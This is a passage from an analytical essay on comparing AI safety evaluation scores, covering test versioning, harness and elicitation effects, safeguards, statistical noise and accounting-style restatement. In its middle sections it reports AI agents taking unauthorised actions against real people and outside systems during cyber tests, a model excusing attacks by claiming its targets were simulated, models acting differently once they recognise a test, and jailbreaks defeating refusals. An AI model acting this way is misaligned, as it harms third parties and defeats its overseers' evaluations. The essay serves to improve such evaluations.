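OpenAI also notes that the scores for older models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly from those it published at launch. It gave nearly the same warning in the o3-mini card. The table compares all four models on the current test and in their current versions, which is useful to a customer deciding whether to move from GPT-5.3 Instant to its successor.

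It also hides how the older models changed after launch. Suppose a model scored 0.95 at launch, a later update reduced this to 0.90, and its successor now scores 0.92. The table will show an improvement from 0.90 to 0.92, although the successor is less safe than the older model was at launch. The launch score in the old system card isn't enough to establish that the model changed, because the difference between 0.95 and 0.90 could also come from a change to the test or from chance. The note doesn't specify which version of each model counts as the latest, or how far any score has moved.

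OpenAI could fix this by running both the launch version and the latest version of each older model on the current test and printing both scores with their snapshot dates. It already prints length-adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions.

### A version number for every test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a public collection of more than 200 tests called Inspect Evals. Each test has a version number and letter, such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires the number to go up when a change could give the same model a different score, such as new data, different prompts, new scoring rules or fixes for bugs that affected results. The letter advances when only the way of running the test changes. For example, renaming a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens" may break a user's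 old commands but does not affect scores. Every new version also needs an entry in a public change log.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates this with MLE-bench, which tests models on machine-learning competitions. In version 3-A, the maintainers dropped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, in 4-B, they raised the time limit per task to six minutes and added settings for processors and memory. They changed the version number from 3 to 4 because the longer limit could raise scores.

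In the guide's example, a tester runs GPT-4o on version 3, upgrades the software, and then runs GPT-5 on version 4. The scores below give the share of valid submissions and are made up for illustration.

| Test version | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 95.5% |

The tester sees only 90.9% and 95.5%, a gap of 4.6 points. When both scores come from the same version of the test, the gap is 3.1 or 3.5 points, so between a quarter and a third of the apparent improvement came from the new test. The remaining gap is small enough to be noise.

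The tester can rerun the old model on the new version of the test, which the guide calls backfilling. This keeps the improvements to the test, but the tester has to rerun every older model in the comparison, and each must still be available. If one isn't, statistical linking may be the only option. The tester can instead freeze the test and run the new model on the old version. Comparing one new model with ten old ones then takes one extra run instead of ten. But the old version keeps its faults, leaked answers and low ceiling, and every future model will need a run on it too. Both remedies can be expensive for tests in which a model works through long tasks with tools.

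Epoch AI chose the first remedy for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, raised its token limits, labeled the new version 2.0.0, and reran what it considered the key models. Their scores improved significantly. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out every result from before the upgrade, so models it didn't rerun no longer appear.

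## Matching the conditions under which models were tested

When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, scores rose although the tasks and models had not changed. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised one model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, built this benchmark to test how well AI systems learn. A model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, must work out the rules and goal, and scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but ARC Prize has published one model's results under twelve sets of conditions, and the same conditions affect tests of dangerous capabilities.

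### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface to the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in it, although the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3%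 to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, though, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it.

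| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The larger differences don't follow a simple rule. Raising reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard harness but less than one with the adapter. In the standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

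OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure, which is 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness, the gain was only 55 points. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect, since more than half of the gain remains when the harness stays fixed.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also gives scores for two competing models.

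| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is probably an adapter score, because the same column gives Argon's adapter score. If so, Fable leads Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter. The three models are 31 points apart in the standard harness but less than three apart with the adapter, where they all score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate them.

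The 70.3% shows how Astra compares with other developers' models when each can carry forward only the notes it writes. The 100% shows how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Customers will usually care more about the 100%, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex use those features. So will someone who wants to know what a malicious customer could do with the model. The 70.3% is better for ranking models, though it also has problems.

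### Two aims that conflict

To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers look for the most it can do. Attackers can try many prompts and tools and keep whatever works, so a low score from a poor setup is weak evidence that the model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for cyber misuse "under deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. To compare models, however, testers need to hold everything but the model constant.

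A fixed comparison tests models A and B under the same conditions and subtracts B's score from A's. A best-effort comparison subtracts the highest score anyone found for B from the highest score anyone found for A, even if the conditions differed. The fixed result depends on which conditions the tester chose, while the best-effort result depends on how many setups each tester tried and how good those setups were.

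Fixed conditions can favour one model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of a model trained differently. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had run GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface, without features that were available for Claude. If it had, the two developers' models did not get the same setup. ARC Prize chose its conditions because it thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under them, and because its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

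Testing models under the same conditions can also hide a difference between them. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single answer, and o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. The test's developer, SecureBio, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling.

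Best effort has a different bias. A developer that compares its own model with a rival's is likely to get better performance from its own, because it knows that model best and has the most reason to improve its setup. In tests of dangerous capabilities, developers have the opposite incentive. A low score may let a laboratory release a model with lighter safeguards, and the easiest way to get a low score is to stop looking for a better setup. If two laboratories have equally dangerous models, the model from the laboratory that put less effort into its setup will appear safer.

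ARC Prize limits this problem in its adapter harness. The adapter provides general memory features but no help with particular games, and tools are off by default. ARC Prize also tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of tuning based on its feedback.

### Effort, budgets, tools and training

A model's rank can depend on its reasoning effort setting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable 5.2 is first on the index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis at its max setting but ties with its rivals at the next setting down. Testing models at settings with the same name wouldn't make the comparison fair, because "high" at one developer need not mean the same amount of reasoning as "high" at another.

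A common token limit is more precise, but it doesn't give every model the same opportunity, because models split text into tokens differently and the harness affects how many tokens they need. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses. A limit that was enough with the adapter could therefore have stopped it halfway through a game in the standard harness.

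Written spending limits may also differ from what testers spend. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but the twelve Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. The most expensive run used no reasoning effort in the standard harness and scored 35.2%. A reader who relied on the policy would underestimate the cost of a run by a factor of up to five.

Giving a model tools changes what its score measures. In an extra run, ARC Prize let Astra write and execute code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with its human testers' results.

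Laboratories' cybersecurity tests have differed in the same way. A November 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute shows that Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 standard penetration-testing tools in a sandbox based on Kali, a version of Linux made for security work. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a command line and Python. Even on identical challenges, the difference in tools could have caused part of any gap between the two models' scores.

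Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their tests. In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Laboratories should therefore check the conditions they report against the logs of the runs.

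Prompts are harder to match than tools. If a tester refines a prompt on one model and then uses it unchanged on the others, it suits the first model best. Anthropic's ExploitBench results moved in opposite directions for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the same prompt may raise one model's score and lower another's. OpenAI named prompting as one of the hidden choices behind benchmark scores but did not estimate its effect on ARC-AGI-3.

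Extra training may matter most for models whose weights are public or could be stolen, since anyone with the weights can train the model further on a dangerous task. In the Future of Life Institute's table from July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested helpful-only models, but neither reported training a model for a specific task or domain. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither practice, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests. These practices may have changed since, but they suggest that the scores published that year understated what a determined attacker with the weights could have achieved, by an amount nobody had measured.

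### Before and after safeguards

A model's rate of harmful answers may be low because it lacks the knowledge, because its developer trained it to refuse, or because a separate filter blocks the requests. The rate is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of requests that pass the filter, the share of those that the model complies with, and the share of its answers that are good enough to help. The three invented systems below have the same rate.

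| System | Requests that pass the filter | Requests the model complies with | Answers good enough to help | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Trained refusal | 100% | 2.5% | 80% | 2% |
| Outside filter | 2.5% | 100% | 80% | 2% |

A jailbreak that defeats the trained refusal would raise the second system's rate to 80%. If someone stole the third model's weights, they could run it without the filter, and its rate would also rise to 80%. The weak model would stay at 2% in both cases, but a more capable successor that also lacked safeguards would have a higher rate.

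A reader needs results from before and after the safeguards to tell these systems apart. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation FAR.AI tried to separate ability from refusal in four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone might make when building a chemical weapon, and counted how often the models complied.

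| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 look similar when only their compliance is compared, but o1 knew much more chemistry, so its safety depended more on its refusals holding. The chemistry test is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, because a model could do well on harmless questions and still be unable to help with a weapon.

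Few developers published enough for readers to make this distinction. Bowen and colleagues surveyed reports on models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that OpenAI gave results from before and after safeguards for o1. Anthropic reported only on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta stated that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, and gave little else. Alibaba reported basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety tests for R1. A reader comparing Anthropic's figures with Google's could not have separated differences between the models from the effect of Google's safeguards.

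A more recent comparison may also have tested models under different conditions. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The announcement doesn't specify whether Astra also ran without them. If it did, the training improved a great deal, but if Astra had the safeguards on, they may account for some or all of the fall.

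### Models that recognise a test

Two models given the same prompt in the same harness may still be tested under different conditions, because one may detect that it is in a test and change its behaviour in response.

In July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI cybersecurity test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, with its cyber safeguards off. UK AISI later replayed the scenario in simulation. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake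 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A newer model can appear safer than an older one just because it recognises more test runs as tests. Suppose two models both attack in 10% of the runs they recognise as tests and in 50% of the others. The older model recognises 20% of the runs, so it attacks in 42% overall (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50%). The newer one recognises 80%, so it attacks in 18%. The measured attack rate has more than halved, although both models would attack equally often in real use if they didn't mistake it for a test.

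A model that thinks it is being watched may behave better, but it may behave worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that the belief in a simulation was partly an excuse, at least for Mythos 5. It doesn't establish why the newer models held back.

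Evaluators can reduce the problem in several ways, but none removes it completely. The easiest is to report the attack rate separately for runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. In the invented example, this would show that nothing had changed. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the runs it comments on may differ in other ways, such as by containing more obvious clues.

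Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table lists "realism filtering", which means removing scenarios that seem artificial, among Anthropic's methods for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To compare two models, the tester needs to run both on the same remaining scenarios, because filtering separately for each model would give them different tests.

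The same table lists an investigation of test awareness inside the model. Researchers can look for internal activity that occurs when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. This could reveal awareness that the model doesn't put into words. But suppressing the activity may also disrupt other processing the model needs for the task, and outsiders usually can't repeat the experiment because they don't have the model's weights.

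Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. This is sensible for a single model because it stops a developer from explaining away an attack. It doesn't help when a newer model behaves well because it has recognised the test. If misbehaviour falls while stated awareness of being tested rises, the fall is weak evidence that the newer model is safer in use, unless some further check supports it.

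### What to report, and which setup to choose

STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and a detailed account of elicitation. Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None of them gave full details of elicitation for any test. To let a reader match two scores, a developer needs to report at least:

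- the harness and its version, including what the model keeps from one step to the next
- the tools available, and whether the model could reach the internet
- the reasoning setting, and the results at any other settings tried
- the limits on tokens, time, money and attempts, and how much the runs used
- the prompts, and which models the tester used to refine them
- whether the tested model was the released one or a helpful-only version, and any extra training for the test
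- which safeguards were on, with trained refusals and outside filters listed separately
- what the prompt told the model about its situation, and how often the model said it was in a test

The right test conditions depend on what the results will be used to decide. A laboratory judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should try to elicit the model's full capability, because underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. To track a behaviour across its own models, the laboratory should test them all, including the older ones, under the same conditions.

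Dual reporting is worth the extra cost for headline results that readers will use for both purposes. ARC Prize spent $26,098 running GPT-6 Astra at max effort in the first harness and another $17,332 in the second. The two scores also have to stay together. The ARC-AGI-3 column in ARC Prize's list of results gives only one score per model, with GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, and anyone who copies only that column will miss that Fable is ahead in the standard harness.

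## Telling a real difference from noise

Two scores can pass all the earlier checks and still differ by chance. Suppose the laboratory in the opening example had kept its grader and settings, and had tested each model on a separate random sample of 500 prompts from one large pool. The old model gave 20 harmful answers (4%) and the new one gave 10 (2%). Other samples would have produced somewhat different counts. So would a second run on the same prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

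### The standard error of a difference

The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a failure rate *p* on *n* independent prompts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 0.88 percentage points for the old model and 0.63 for the new one. For the difference between two separately measured rates, the errors combine as squares:

√(0.88² + 0.63²) ≈ 1.08 points

Dividing the 2-point difference by 1.08 gives a *z* value of about 1.9. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, because two equally safe models would produce a gap at least that large only 5% of the time. The laboratory's result falls just short. Its 95% confidence interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points. The improvement may well be real, but because the interval includes zero, the test hasn't ruled out chance.

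These formulas are old, but AI developers were slow to use them. When *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set them out for language models, most question-and-answer tests still lacked error bars. Some system cards now include them. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals for a set of jailbreak tests.

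Readers often compare the gap between two scores with the standard error of one score, which is too small a threshold. The Inspect Evals guide advises treating gaps within about two standard errors as noise, but elsewhere it sets the limit at one. If two equally safe models are tested on separate prompts and their scores have the same standard error, the scores will differ by more than one standard error about 48% of the time and by more than two about 16% of the time.

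### When both models answer the same prompts

If both models answer the same 500 prompts, the laboratory can compare them prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for every model, and a paired comparison removes much of the noise from drawing too many or too few hard prompts. The standard error becomes √((*s* − *d*²)/*n*), where *s* is the share of prompts that exactly one model failed and *d* is the difference between the failure rates. The failure rates are 4% and 2% in every row below.

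| Both failed | Only the old model failed | Only the new model failed | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 prompts | 20 | 10 | 1.09 points | 1.8 |
| 5 prompts | 15 | 5 | 0.89 points | 2.2 |
| 10 prompts | 10 | 0 | 0.63 points | 3.2 |

So the difference between the same two rates can be significant or not, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap. An outsider who has only the rates can't tell which row applies. For a simple test like this one, the laboratory would need to publish only one more number, the count of prompts that both models failed.

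The overlap also determines how small a difference a planned test can detect. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), which covers compressed models, asks testers to commit in advance to an estimate of how often the two versions will disagree. It then uses that estimate to calculate the smallest difference the test can reliably detect.

### Related prompts and repeated runs

All these formulas assume independent prompts. Test writers often produce several versions of one request, and a model that fails one version is likely to fail the others. This increases the standard error by a factor of roughly √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. *ρ* is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if a model always fails all the prompts in a group or none. If the laboratory's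 500 prompts were ten versions of each of 50 requests, with *ρ* at 0.2, the standard error of the difference would rise from 1.08 to 1.8 points and *z* would fall to 1.1.

When questions share a source, the simple standard error, which treats them as independent, can be much too small. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems made from templates. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Grouping matters less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects.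 Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two of the projects give about the same precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Differences between policy areas, such as weapons and fraud, add no noise if every version of the test has the same number of prompts from each area. Using a mathematics test sorted by subject and difficulty, Qiu found that the usual intervals were far too narrow when the mix of questions varied between draws, but wide enough when it was fixed.

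Running each prompt several times reduces only the noise in the model's answers. With *n* prompts and *K* runs per prompt, the variance of the average score is (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*, where *B* is the variance between prompts and *W* is the variance between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a test has 500 prompts and the old model has a 4% chance of failing each one. Ten runs per prompt would then cut the standard error from 0.88 to 0.28 points. If the model instead always fails the same 4% of prompts and never fails the rest, the standard error stays at 0.88 points. A laboratory that counts the ten runs of each prompt as independent results, 5,000 in all, will report a standard error of 0.28 points in both cases.

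*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that, for many capability tests, most of the noise comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming questions. If two models each solve about half of them, and the tester runs each question once and ignores the pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

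Whether variation between prompts counts as noise depends on the question being asked about the model. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all questions of that kind. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Safety claims nearly always need generalized accuracy, because real users will send prompts that aren't in the test.

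### When no failures occur

The usual formula gives a standard error of zero when a model scores 0%, as if there were no uncertainty in the result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that intervals based on this formula are often too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend Wilson intervals, which date from 1927, or simple Bayesian ones, because both have a sensible width even at 0% and 100%.

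The upper limit on the failure rate is easy to calculate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a model that never fails in 300 trials may still fail about once in a hundred. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the general version of this bound, which also covers tests with some failures, to guarantee a maximum error rate for AI graders.

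OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorised target and reported rates of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Even with only 50 independent trials per model, chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large. But after 50 trials with no failures, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, compared with 0.1% after 3,000. These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Suppose a tester runs each of ten scenarios thirty times and sees no failures. If each scenario either always or never triggers the behaviour, the 300 trials provide only as much information as ten, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

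### How many prompts a comparison near zero needs

The laboratory's test was too small. If the true failure rates are 4% and 2%, a test with 500 separate prompts per model has only a 46% chance of finding a significant difference. The table gives the number of prompts per model needed for an 80% chance, the usual target, when the new model fails half as often as the old one.

| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per model |
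|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | about 470,000 |

To reliably detect a halving of a low failure rate, a tester needs enough prompts for the old model to fail about 47 times, so rarer failures require more prompts. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed if their failures overlap. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed, about 390 shared prompts are enough to tell a 4% failure rate from a 2% one.

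Models are hard to tell apart when their scores are near 0% or 100%. In one of OpenAI's tests, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. A successor that failed half as often would score 99.995%, and confirming the improvement would take hundreds of thousands of prompts. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them. Harder prompts raise the failure rate enough for a test of ordinary size to detect changes.

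### Errors that more prompts do not remove

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, which the agency published in January 2026 and opened for comment until the end of March. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. In February, a report by Keller and colleagues demonstrated a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. This method often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions.

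An interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation, usually the choice of questions or the variation between runs. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the wording of prompts, the choice of grader and the temperature setting. Adding questions does not reduce the error from these sources, so a bigger test produces a narrower interval that is more likely to miss the true value. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same result for disagreement between AI graders. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found typical standard errors to be 40% to 60% too small. If that held for the invented laboratory, its real standard error would be between 1.8 and 2.7 points.

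Some of the error from wording and grading cancels when both models are tested with the same wording and the same grader, but a grader's bias against one model does not. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore recommends comparing models item by item and reporting an interval for the difference.

Grader errors are especially troublesome when a laboratory wants to show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. People check a small sample of answers to estimate the grader's error rates, and the laboratory lowers the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose the limit is 1% and the laboratory uses the earlier grader, which turned a true rate of 1% into a reported rate of about 1.9%. If people have estimated its error rates from 50 harmful answers and 500 harmless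 ones, and the AI grades 10,000 answers, then under the paper's formula a model passes only with a reported rate below about 1.13%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 0.15%. Grading a million answers would raise the pass mark only to 1.16%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 harmless answers that people checked, so the laboratory would gain more by having people check more answers.

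### When a real difference matters

With enough prompts, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. A fall from 2.0% to 1.9% would pass the usual test with about 150,000 prompts per model, but few readers would act on it, so it is not material. FASB treats an omission or misstatement as material if, in the circumstances, it is large enough that correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. By analogy, a change in a safety score is material if it would probably alter a reasonable reader's decision, such as whether to release a model or which safeguards to require.

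FASB declines to set a single numerical threshold. It holds that the size of an item is generally not enough to judge by without considering its nature, and that no general standard could cover everything an experienced person would consider. The same applies to safety scores. One percentage point hardly matters for a model that exceeds its authorised target 48% of the time, but a rise from 0% to 1% in how often a model gives usable help with a biological weapon would matter a great deal.

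A change that crosses a threshold for action is the most likely to be material, but that still depends on the circumstances. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.26 tasks below the pass mark in Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint. The shortfall made no difference to Anthropic, but it would have been material for a laboratory required to tighten its security after a pass. If the checkpoint's 45 tasks are treated as a sample of long programming tasks in general, the shortfall was also well within the noise, because the standard error could be as large as 3.3 tasks.

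People may disagree about whether a difference between small rates matters, because a large relative change can be a tiny absolute one. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the model's system card, called this "importantly worse" but still acceptable. A company whose customers often ask about chemistry might find it unacceptable.

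FASB leaves materiality to those who understand the organisation's circumstances, so in practice the organisation makes the first judgement. This is a weakness when a laboratory has a commercial reason to judge a decline in safety immaterial. The laboratory could reduce the problem by publishing, before the test, the smallest decline that would change its decision.

This would also prevent a common misreading of non-significant results. OpenAI described a decline in Astra's score on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant, which means that chance could explain the decline, not that the model is as safe as its predecessor. A rise from 2% to 4% in the invented laboratory's failure rate would also have been non-significant, with an interval that included a worsening of up to 4.1 points. To claim that safety has not materially declined, a laboratory has to show that the interval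 excludes a material decline. If it regards one point as material and both models really fail 2% of the time, it needs about 2,400 separate prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing this at the one-sided 5% level.

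## Revising past scores when a method changes or an error is found

A laboratory that improves a test must decide what to do with the scores it published from the old version. Companies face the same decision when they change how they value their inventory or find a mistake in last year's accounts. US accounting standards have covered such changes and corrections since 1971, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board reversed the main rule in 2005.

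### What accounting requires

FASB's predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board, set the earlier rule in Opinion 20. A company that changed its accounting method usually left past years as they were. It calculated how much the new method would have changed its profits in those years and included the total in the current year's income. FASB's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005), known as Statement 154 and now part of Topic 250 in FASB's codified standards, replaced this with retrospective application, which means the company recalculates past years as if it had always used the new method.

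In one of the Statement's examples, a company switches from treating its newest stock as sold first (LIFO) to treating its oldest stock as sold first (FIFO). The last column below applies the general rule of Opinion 20, although the Opinion made an exception for this switch.

| Year | Net income under the old method | Retrospective application | General rule of Opinion 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $648 | $636 | $648 |
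| 2 | $540 | $576 | $540 |
| 3 | $470 | $482 | $506 |

The $506 includes $24 that belongs to years 1 and 2. Income therefore seems to fall by 6% in year 3, but it falls by 16% when both years are calculated with the new method.

FASB also requires retrospective application in some cases where the accounts come to cover a different group of companies, but not for changes of estimate. A change of estimate follows from new information, such as how many customers won't pay or how long a machine will last. If a company learns in year 5 that a machine will last eight years instead of ten, it doesn't rewrite its accounts for year 2, because those accounts were right given the information it had then. With an error, the company could have got the figure right at the time. FASB counts as errors arithmetic mistakes, misapplied accounting rules, and the oversight or misuse of facts that existed when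 the company prepared the accounts.

| Reason for the revision | Past figures | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Change of method | Recalculated, unless impracticable | What changed and why the new method is preferable; the effect on current and past figures; the reasons if some past periods could not be recalculated |
| Change of estimate | Left alone | The effect on current income, if the change is material or affects several future periods |
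| Error | Restated | That the earlier accounts were wrong, what the error was, and its effect on each affected line in each past period |

A company may change its method only if a new standard requires the change or the company shows that the new method is preferable.

The exception for impracticable cases is narrow. A company can use it if it has made every reasonable effort and still can't recalculate its past figures, if it would have to guess what its managers intended, or if it can't separate what it knew at the time from what it learned later. Some companies asked for an exception where the work would involve "undue cost or effort", but FASB did not adopt that wording. A company that has lost its oldest records must still apply the new method from the earliest date it can.

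Critics of retrospective application argued that it would discourage companies from adopting better methods and that frequent revisions would weaken public confidence in accounts. FASB kept the rule because it makes accounts consistent from year to year. To protect confidence, it reserved the word "restatement" for correcting errors, so that readers can distinguish an improved method from a corrected mistake.

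### Large errors, small errors and executive pay

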